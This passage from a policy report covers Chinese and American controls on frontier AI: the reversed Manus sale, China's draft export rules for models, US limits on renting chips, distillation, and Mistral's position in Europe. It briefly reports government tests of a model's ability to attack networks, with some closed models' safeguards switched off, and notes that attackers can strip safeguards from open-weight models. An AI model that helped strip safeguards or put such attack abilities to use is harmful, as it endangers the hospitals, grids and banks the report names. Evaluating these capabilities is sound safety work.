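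The rules apply to direct and indirect investments in China. The NDRC's brief public notice did not explain how they covered the sale of Manus, but the NDRC must have regarded the sale as an indirect purchase of a Chinese business or its technology. On that reading, Beijing could review the sale of almost any start-up that began in China, wherever it is now registered.

Meta had to give up its ownership of Manus. The order could reverse the sale, but if Meta's engineers had already learned how Manus's agent worked, they would keep that knowledge.

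By October, Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million in its first funding round since the split, according to Peng. It was also reopening its Beijing office, hiring heavily and turning towards personal AI assistants, a market Meta is pursuing too.

Beijing had little direct authority over Meta or a Singaporean company, but it had other ways to apply pressure. The Financial Times reported in March that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. Meta also earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024. Either fact might explain why Meta gave up Manus after buying it.

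The Manus case is strong evidence for party-state control because Beijing prevailed even though the founders wanted to sell, the buyer had agreed to pay, and the company had left China. Manus was a less important target than a frontier developer, but a similar sale of DeepSeek or Moonshot would be easier to stop because their researchers and operating companies are still in China.

### Foreign money and staff travel

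Several other limits on Chinese AI companies are known only from press reports. Most rely on anonymous sources, and some describe private instructions that officials could change without announcing it.

| Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Order to undo the Manus purchase, April 2026 | Official notice |
| Tighter rules for overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data, June 2026 | Published rules |
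| Export-control investigations of other AI start-ups that moved abroad | Press reports |
| Instruction to Moonshot not to take American money without permission, April 2026 | Press reports |
| New restrictions on who can fund AI start-ups | Press report of a discussion, with no published rule |
| Ban on Manus's founders leaving China | Press reports |
| Restrictions on travel by DeepSeek's staff, 2025 | Press reports |

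The United States also restricts these investments. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain AI models, including general models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and models meant for military use. The Treasury reportedly asked Benchmark about its investment in Manus. In October 2026, the government issued its first fine under these rules, over a Chinese robotics AI deal, according to a report that Peng cites. An American fund that wanted to invest in Moonshot might therefore need to satisfy both governments.

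Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving the country if they decide the trip could endanger national security. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that Washington might detain an executive to gain an advantage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These reports suggest that Beijing wants to limit foreign travel by AI specialists, but they do not establish a general ban.

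### From private talks to a published draft

In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and more open models, including some not yet released. Officials also considered making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law.

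The ministry was still consulting companies later that month. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the proposals also covered training data and chip designs.

Chinese legal experts had proposed an even stricter system in May, at a round table summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or limit them to domestic use. This would have threatened the business of any company that attracts foreign customers by publishing its best model.

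On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a milder proposal. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export the technologies the catalogue prohibits, and they need a licence for those it restricts. They can freely export unlisted technologies unless another law applies. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, counts four earlier revisions of the catalogue (*輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正*, 2025).

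The ministries have used this catalogue before to gain a say in a foreign sale. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, the ministries added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable.

The AI part of the new draft includes these controls:

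- *Training data.* 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains that the draft would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. These are two grades of sensitive data in Chinese law, and core data is the more sensitive.
- *Sensitive uses.* Agents above a certain level of performance would be restricted. The draft would prohibit exports of agent technology that mainly serves critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.
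- *Hacking.* Technology for generating and altering malicious code would be prohibited, and AI-assisted searches for software flaws would be restricted.
- *Hardware.* The draft covers technology for designing AI chips and connecting them in large clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions designs for chips built in layers.

The draft also sets numerical thresholds, which 玉渊谭天 lists as more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. MiniMax's M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but, by one count, ranks outside the top ten. It is covered because of its size if meeting one threshold is enough, but probably not covered if a model must meet all three. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts exports of models above 2 trillion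 parameters, which suggests that size alone is enough.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of what a model can do, since developers can make a smaller model more capable by training it better. They could also avoid the rule by staying just below 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten measure is harder to avoid, but it depends on what foreign companies release. If American models hold all ten places, no Chinese model meets it, so this part of the control covers more models only as China catches up.

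Companies seem to have influenced the draft, as they did the 2023 rules on generative AI. Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, lawyers who took part in the discussions, told 玉渊谭天, an account linked to state media, that the ministries had changed several technical limits since the first version and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The account has reason to describe the consultation favourably, but the automatic licences for open-weight releases are a real concession compared with the options officials and legal experts were discussing in the summer.

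### Registration for release abroad

The new list was a draft, open for comment until November 15, but the duty to register began on the day of the announcement, so the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, is only partly right. The duty lasts until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue. The announcement gives no date for adoption, but the previous revision took just over six months from draft to adoption. If this one takes about as long, the final catalogue will come in spring 2027, and registration will continue until then.

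A company must register before it transfers a listed technology to a foreign owner or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register if ownership or actual control of the technology passes to a foreign party. This second rule would cover a sale like that of Manus if the company still held listed technology in China. The ministry would then learn of the sale before it closed rather than having to undo it afterwards.

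On the registration form, companies state who is exporting and receiving the technology, its destination country and purpose, and how much the exporter expects to earn. Companies have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement describes no test to pass, so registration is a duty to inform the government rather than a licensing requirement. Registration still gives officials time to object under other laws, and a company that depends on their goodwill would probably listen.

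DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within about a week, according to 玉渊谭天. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and overseas licensing. This registration is separate from the approval a chatbot needs before launching to the Chinese public.

The speed suggests that registration is not very demanding, at least for well-known companies. It might take longer for a small company that had not taken part in the ministry's consultations and was unsure whether the rules applied to it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state-linked account's assurance that AI companies can continue their commercial work "as usual". Foreign customers were using DeepSeek's models before October, so the registrations allowed an existing business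 to continue.

### Serving a model and exporting it

The Commerce Ministry considers restricted technology exported when it moves from inside China to another country. On that basis, the ministry's spokesperson said the controls on models would not cover foreigners who use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, though they would cover a copy of the model installed on servers abroad.

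| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website, programming interface or online software | No export licence |
| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | No export licence |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
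| Weights already public | Exempt |

Suppose Kapok, the imaginary chatbot from Guangzhou, runs on a restricted model with 3 trillion parameters. Its developer has kept the weights private. A bank in Jakarta uses Kapok to draft replies to customers' emails, and sends each email to the developer's servers in Guangzhou. The bank receives only text, so the developer needs no export licence.

Now suppose the bank's lawyers object to sending customers' emails to China, and the bank asks to run Kapok on its own servers. The developer would have to send the weights to Jakarta, which counts as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Under the present rules, the developer first registers the deal, giving the bank's name and the expected price. Once the final catalogue takes effect, the developer will need an export licence, which the ministry can refuse.

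The developer could also install Kapok in its own data centre in Singapore. This would still be an export, but the developer would keep control of the weights, and the ministry treats the risk as lower. It offers an automatic licence for such cases, through a procedure it describes as close to immediate.

In June, by contrast, the American government treated foreign use of two hosted models as an export. The Chinese draft depends more on where the technology is physically located. It also favours Chinese developers, which can sell a model's answers to foreigners while the model stays within Beijing's jurisdiction. A customer could still train a competing model on those answers, and the draft's rule on online access would not prevent this.

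The treatment of open-weight models is harder to explain. If the developer published Kapok's weights under an automatic licence, the Jakarta bank or a foreign army could download them the next morning without asking anyone. The ministry would examine a private sale to one identified bank more closely than a release to the whole world. The registration form also has a field for the recipient of the technology, but an open release has no single recipient.

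One possible reason is that a private sale often includes help that a download does not, such as training methods or engineers who adapt the model. Another is that Beijing sees open models as a way to gain influence abroad and accepts the loss of control. The ministry's explanation supports the second reason, since the ministry describes easy licensing as a way to promote open-source development and international cooperation.

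### After people have downloaded the weights

Suppose the developer publishes Kapok's weights on Monday, and by Friday 10,000 people in 60 countries have copies. The following week, officials decide that Kapok is too good at finding flaws in software. They can order the developer to remove the files from its website and keep the next version private, and they can punish the developer if it failed to register. But they cannot delete a copy in Brazil, or stop the person who has it from changing the model and passing it on.

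The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek's published models will stay available whatever the final catalogue contains, as long as someone abroad keeps hosting them. But 财联社 reports that the 23 technologies include methods for training large models, so DeepSeek might need a licence to teach a foreign partner unpublished methods for building a successor to one of its published models.

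Under an automatic licence, officials learn that a release is coming but have little time to test the model. They could make the licence conditional on a longer review, or stop offering it for the strongest models.

### Security, bargaining power and talent

The ministry's main public reason for the controls is security. Its spokesperson warned that AI tools for writing malicious code could help attackers break into critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. The concern is reasonable, and the draft prohibits exports of that technology. It is less clear how the ministry will separate such tools from general models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws as Fable 5. Few frontier models could leave China if officials classified every model with that ability as hacking technology, but much of the danger would remain if they classified only specialised tools.

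Two people familiar with the summer talks told Reuters that Chinese authorities were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese interests, according to AsiaOne. Keeping Chinese models in the country would not protect China from Mythos, though it might stop foreigners from studying the Chinese models for weaknesses.

Bargaining power probably matters as much. 玉渊谭天 describes the controls as a way to block particular transfers and give China more influence over international technology rules. A licensing system lets officials delay one deal, approve another and offer easier terms to friendly countries. The draft promises more convenience for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. The ministry says the revision targets no particular country. This is true of the technical limits but harder to reconcile with preferential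 treatment for members.

Withholding a model gives a government little leverage if foreign customers can easily replace it. Chinese developers have attracted these customers by offering capable models at low prices and letting them keep the weights. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes how developers and research institutions outside China have come to rely on these models as an alternative to American ones. If Beijing restricted releases now, it might push those users towards competitors before they depended on Chinese models enough to make concessions. Competitors such as the American company Reflection, which introduced an open model in October, are already trying to win them over.

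The ministry's explanation of the October draft does not mention talent, but the Manus case and the reported travel limits suggest that officials want to keep it in China. Manus's return to Beijing makes the policy look successful, but the founders lost a sale worth about $2 billion, and other entrepreneurs will have noticed. Some may decide not to move their companies abroad, while others may start them in Singapore or California and hire nobody in China, so that Beijing has less leverage over them.

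The October rules seem to place little immediate burden on developers that publish their weights. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage told 财联社 that many foreign customers had been waiting because they were unsure about the legal risk of Chinese models, and that a clear procedure would reassure them. The founder of a start-up selling to businesses abroad said smaller companies had been cautious for the same reason. Both were speaking anonymously to a Chinese financial news service, but their argument is sensible, because a company can plan around a known requirement more easily than around rumours of a ban.

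The longer-term harm depends on whether officials keep granting the automatic licences. A German manufacturer that builds its software around a Chinese open-weight model can keep the current version indefinitely, but it cannot be sure of getting the next one, and in a year the current version may be well behind competing models. Even if Beijing never refused a release, that uncertainty could lead the manufacturer to choose a slightly worse model from a country it trusts to keep publishing.

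The draft avoids a dispute with DeepSeek over open weights for now, because the company can still publish its models and officials benefit from the foreign users they attract. A conflict is more likely if DeepSeek builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Such a model would also be the company's best chance yet to win customers from its American competitors.

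## American limits on chips and on copying models

A Chinese developer needs a great deal of computing power to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos, and American companies design the best chips for this. The US government decides which American chips DeepSeek and Moonshot may buy and, since November 19, 2026, how many they may rent abroad, though it owns no part of either company and has no say over what they release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made it harder to train a competing model on their models' answers. Several Chinese companies reported delays or lower targets in November 2026, only partly because of the new rental rule.

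### The controls before November

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls extend to foreign products made with American technology, so they cover Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them. In response, Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed just within the limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on one of these, the H800. BIS tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024.

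BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the policy for some chips. Officials had generally presumed that they would refuse licences for exports to China, but the revision let them decide case by case on chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It did not extend this to the newer Blackwell chips. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which gives it a financial reason to approve those sales.

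BIS's old advisory opinions also exempted computing power supplied through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not buy 10,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Hangzhou could therefore rent 10,000 in Malaysia.

### The November rule

The new rule restricts this kind of renting. BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

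| Activity | Treatment in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supplying advanced American chips to China, or to a Chinese company elsewhere | Licence needed |
| Using them abroad to serve a Chinese company, up to the threshold | No licence under the new rule |
| Using them abroad to serve a Chinese company, above the threshold | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Running recommendations for a shop or social network | Exempt from the new limit on data centres |
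| Shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the recipient or its parent is American and the exporter files reports |
| Using an American model over the internet | Not covered |

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 TPP, so about 760 H200s reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing power under the rule to run experiments and serve customers, but not to train a frontier model at one site.

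Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 700 H200s, about 11 million TPP, to Moonshot. The owner would need a licence to rent it another 100, because the total would pass 12 million. Splitting the chips between two buildings wouldn't avoid this if the buildings worked as a unified whole, since BIS would count them together, according to Morrison Foerster. Moonshot could still rent from several unconnected owners. But chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so scattered chips are much more useful for answering customers than for training.

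The data centre's owner, not Moonshot, has to get the licence. Owners that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Malaysian owner that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has good reason to drop a Chinese customer, even if it doubts that Washington can regulate a rental contract in Malaysia.

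Whether the rule covers a company depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A start-up that moved to Singapore and shed its Chinese parent, as Manus did, might escape the limit, although data-centre operators must also check whether a customer has Chinese owners behind it. The rule gives Chinese founders a reason to leave China at a time when Beijing is making it harder to leave.

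The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. It does not restrict Chinese access to American models, and it abolishes the export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. Anthropic and OpenAI block most Chinese customers from using Claude and ChatGPT. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever it is based.

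### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, saves computing power. Without distillation, a developer can teach a model mathematics by having it attempt each problem thousands of times and rewarding the correct attempts. With worked solutions from a better model, it needs far fewer attempts. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but it is not in itself a crime.

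Distillation weakens chip controls because the American company has already done much of the expensive computing on its own chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from it.

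In October 2026 Anthropic reported attempts to distil Claude on an industrial scale. It responded by making the model's step-by-step reasoning harder to extract and by separating its models more strictly from one another, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). These defences are limited because Anthropic must still give paying customers useful answers, and anyone can train a model on those answers.

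The government has done less. By mid-October it had no comprehensive policy on distillation, Zhou writes. It also had not put any developer of Chinese open-weight models on the Entity List for distillation. Foreign organizations on that list need a licence to receive American goods. For now, the government depends on private companies to protect the American lead from copying, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

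### The delays reported in November

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a sudden crisis for Chinese developers. The companies describe their situation in milder terms and differ in how much they blame the new rule.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. The rule is unlikely to have caused the first delay, since it took effect only on November 19 and gave existing suppliers until February. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23. The company says GLM-5.4 matches models three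 or four times its size, which would make the delay less harmful.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule does not cut off all of that power, because it allows renting below the threshold and lets officials grant licences above it.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on a November 18 call that the restrictions would affect training and that the company's next model might take longer, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Tencent had also left some prepaid computing contracts, according to notes on the call by 卫夕指北 in *小微日活3000万* (2026). Leaving those contracts is the best evidence that the rule had an immediate effect, because Tencent had already acted on it.

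Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 percent next year, citing the export rules and uncertain supplies. Cloud revenue had grown by 53 percent in the latest quarter and 45 percent in the one before, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, so the top of Wu's range would match the earlier quarter's rate. The long-term effect may be larger, since 财新网 reports that Alibaba may also lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032.

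Executives who miss a target have an incentive to blame Washington, but prices provide some evidence that does not depend on what executives say. The Business Times reports that the cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. In China, export-controlled chips have become more expensive. One would expect both changes if the rule cut Chinese companies off from foreign chips, though rental prices also change for other reasons.

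### How far behind Chinese models are

On Artificial Analysis' index, the best Chinese models are more than 14 points behind the two leading American ones. This gap can't be converted precisely into time. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag runs only to 2025, so it may be out of date.

In a July 2026 assessment, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, shortly before its weights were due for release. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report the results in *Sovereign by necessity*.

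| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in browser software that the model exploited to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The browser flaws come from the benchmark ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network attack.

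The samples are small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, and K3's overall hacking score is based only on the 41 browser flaws. But all three comparisons favour the closed models by a wide margin, so the gap is probably real. The results do not show how far K3 was behind in other fields, and Moonshot has since released a successor.

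The testers also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers of those models would face these safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for a criminal may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

### Private capital or chips

One explanation for the American lead is that private investors fund ambitious companies and leave them free to experiment, while Chinese developers have to satisfy the party-state. The other is that American companies have more and better chips.

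The first explanation cannot be based on ownership, because founders control DeepSeek and Moonshot much as they do Meta. Differences in funding could support it, since Anthropic's listing raised about seven times as much as DeepSeek's autumn funding round, but the largest Chinese companies are not short of cash. Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier, yet the company still expects its next model to take longer.

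China's lag in AI could also result from state direction. The filing procedure delays a chatbot's public launch in mainland China but not the model's training. Training a model to avoid political subjects takes some effort but seems unlikely to make it worse at finding software flaws. Restrictions on foreign travel and investment may do more harm over time by isolating researchers and discouraging founders.

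The chip explanation has better evidence. One estimate in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and China's at 10 percent. Only around a third of China's share comes from Chinese-made chips, another third comes from legally imported chips, and the rest comes from chips smuggled in or otherwise imported by evading the rules. The estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling. Tencent's statement fits the same explanation, since the company expects trouble with training, which needs the best chips, but not with answering users' requests, which Chinese chips can handle.

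The two explanations are hard to separate because American companies use private capital to buy chips. Some comparisons would help:

- *Chinese developers before and after February 2027.* Their ownership and their regulator will stay the same while the supply of rented chips shrinks. If chips matter most, companies that rely on overseas data centres should fall behind DeepSeek, which has used Huawei's Chinese chips for some of its training. The new defences against distillation complicate this test because they arrived at about the same time.
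- *American and Chinese models trained with equal computing power.* If the Chinese models did as well, chips would explain the gap. If they did worse, the cause would have to be something else, such as talent, data or management. Developers rarely publish the necessary figures, and distillation would flatter any model that had learned from a competitor's answers.
- *Private developers in other free countries.* Woodward and Rogoyski find that a few firms in just two countries produce the most capable models. Private ownership and political freedom are evidently not enough without computing power on a huge scale.
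- *Richer and poorer developers within China.* Moonshot works under tighter computing limits than Alibaba but shares first place among Chinese developers. More chips do not guarantee a better model, although this says little about state direction, which applies to both companies.

No state-owned company with unrestricted access to chips has tried to build a frontier model, so the comparison that would best test the effect of ownership does not exist. On present evidence, the shortage of chips probably accounts for more of the gap than state direction does.

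### Competition inside China

The controls affect Chinese companies unequally. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects specialist developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot to face the most pressure. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and plans to release a new one, the Zhenwu V900, in early 2027. It expects its own chip unit to supply most of the AI computing power it adds after 2027, Caixin reports.

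A specialist that loses its overseas data centre will have to rent more computing power in China, from suppliers such as Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned telecom companies. Tencent already invests in its competitors and, according to Lau, its office assistant WorkBuddy is the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models. A developer that relies on a competitor for investment, revenue and computing power may find it difficult to compete on price or to refuse a takeover.

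The American rule is meant to weaken Chinese developers, but it could also strengthen the party-state's control over them. As long as Moonshot can rent chips in Malaysia, Chinese officials have limited power over its computing supply. Once it depends on data centres in China, officials can put pressure on the supplier or favour companies that cooperate.

The controls protect every leading American developer from Chinese competition, whoever owns it. If the Treasury held a large stake in OpenAI, foreign governments would have more reason to see a rule that delayed Moonshot as protectionism.

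### The lead and the turn to open weights

Supporters of the controls can argue that Chinese developers would be closer to the frontier if they could buy any chip they wanted. The delays at Tencent and Z.ai give this argument some support. Sun thinks the gap could widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips.

Critics reply that because of the controls, Chinese companies learned to do more with less computing power. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power. They also counted how often programmers copied software projects related to language models in order to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, these copies, called forks, rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones.

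The Chinese increase amounts to one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and it measures interest rather than ability. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the controls caused the increase. Some controls came shortly before releases that would have interested programmers anyway. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released R1 five days after the Biden administration published its chip rule of January 2025. Chinese policy had favoured open-source software since 2015, and publishing weights is a cheap way for a little-known company to win foreign users.

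The two views are compatible, because controls can slow the best Chinese models while making the cheaper ones more efficient and more popular abroad. Efficiency alone does not close the gap, since when DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of training, American companies can use it too, with several times as many chips. But a bank or a factory may not need the best model, and may be better served by a slightly weaker one that it can download and run itself.

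Nvidia may eventually lose its Chinese customers for good because of the controls. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said Chinese chips now handle far more output than the company had expected a year ago. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Alibaba's Wu said, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Both companies have reason to reassure investors, and Tencent was describing running models, which is easier than training them. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, and that model's performance will better indicate how long American controls can hold back the best Chinese developers.

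## Europe and other countries that depend on foreign models

For most Western countries, the leading AI companies are private and foreign. A German hospital that uses Claude depends on decisions by Anthropic in San Francisco and the Commerce Department in Washington, and German voters don't choose who runs either. Western frontier AI could therefore stay entirely private and most Western governments still have little say over the models their citizens use. Mistral, a Paris company, is Europe's main attempt to change this.

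### Mistral's shareholders and customers

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and two former Meta researchers founded Mistral in April 2023. Most of its known investors are private, and many are foreign. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for 11 percent of Mistral and became its largest shareholder, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). ASML's finance chief took a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, Capital Brief reported.

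A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* explains that the European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. EQT, a private Swedish firm, manages it. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Belgian state-owned bank Belfius as investors.

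The public investors have not disclosed their stakes, but €3 billion buys at most about 14 percent of a company worth €21 billion, and private investors supplied part of the €3 billion. Bpifrance also holds shares from earlier rounds. On present evidence, Mistral's ownership looks rather like DeepSeek's, mostly private with several small public stakes, but their governments differ in what they can order the companies to do.

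The French state supports Mistral in other ways. President Emmanuel Macron has encouraged large companies to do business with it and made it a key beneficiary of a €109 billion national AI plan, according to The Daily Upside. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for using Mistral's models. Asplund's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* describes sales to governments across Europe, but the customers Mistral names most prominently are companies such as Airbus and HSBC. It is unclear how much of Mistral's revenue comes from governments, and therefore how much pressure they could apply as buyers.

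A buyer from outside Europe would also need the French economy ministry's permission to take control of the company, because France treats AI as a sensitive field. Beijing used a similar power against Meta's purchase of Manus, although France would normally act before a sale closed.

### How far Large 4 trails the frontier

On October 6, 2026, Mistral previewed Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. It planned to test the model for three weeks with developers, security specialists and government authorities, then publish the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It released the weights on October 29. Officials took part in the testing, but Mistral chose the schedule itself, so the release decision was private.

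Mistral's Large 4 scores 26 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the best Chinese models score 47. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview scored 38, though on an older version of the index, and already trailed models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

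Mistral's Large 4 is better at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, its score rose from 28 percent in the preview to 41 percent at release, level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, finds it "mid-pack overall" and notes that many of the favourable figures come from Mistral. On one security test, Large 4 beat every other model partly because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the task.

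Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 Nvidia chips over two months. If each chip ran at 40 percent of its top speed of roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the run took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The cluster draws 10 megawatts, which Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

Mistral, a private company in a free country, is thus well behind Chinese developers that work under a party-state and American chip controls. A shortage of computing power probably explains much of the gap, and a shortage of money explains much of the shortage of computing power, since Anthropic's November listing raised about 34 times as much as Mistral's September round. Computing power cannot be the whole explanation, because several Chinese developers have done better than Mistral with restricted access to chips.

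### What the June shutdown meant for allies

When the American export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Customers who had bought access through a large cloud platform lost it too, because the order applied to Anthropic and the platforms could no longer offer the models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no claim under their contracts, since Anthropic was obeying the law.

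Approved US organizations also got Mythos 5 back first, while a British bank with the same software flaws had to wait. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski use this to argue more broadly that a country can lose its best tools for defending against hackers while its enemies keep similar ones. Frontier models are becoming useful for protecting hospitals, power grids and banks, but the government of the country that produces a model can cut off access within days, even to allies. Attackers may keep similar abilities through ordinary commercial accounts or open-weight models whose safeguards they have removed.

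Woodward and Rogoyski think that training a national model is out of reach for nearly every state. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI.

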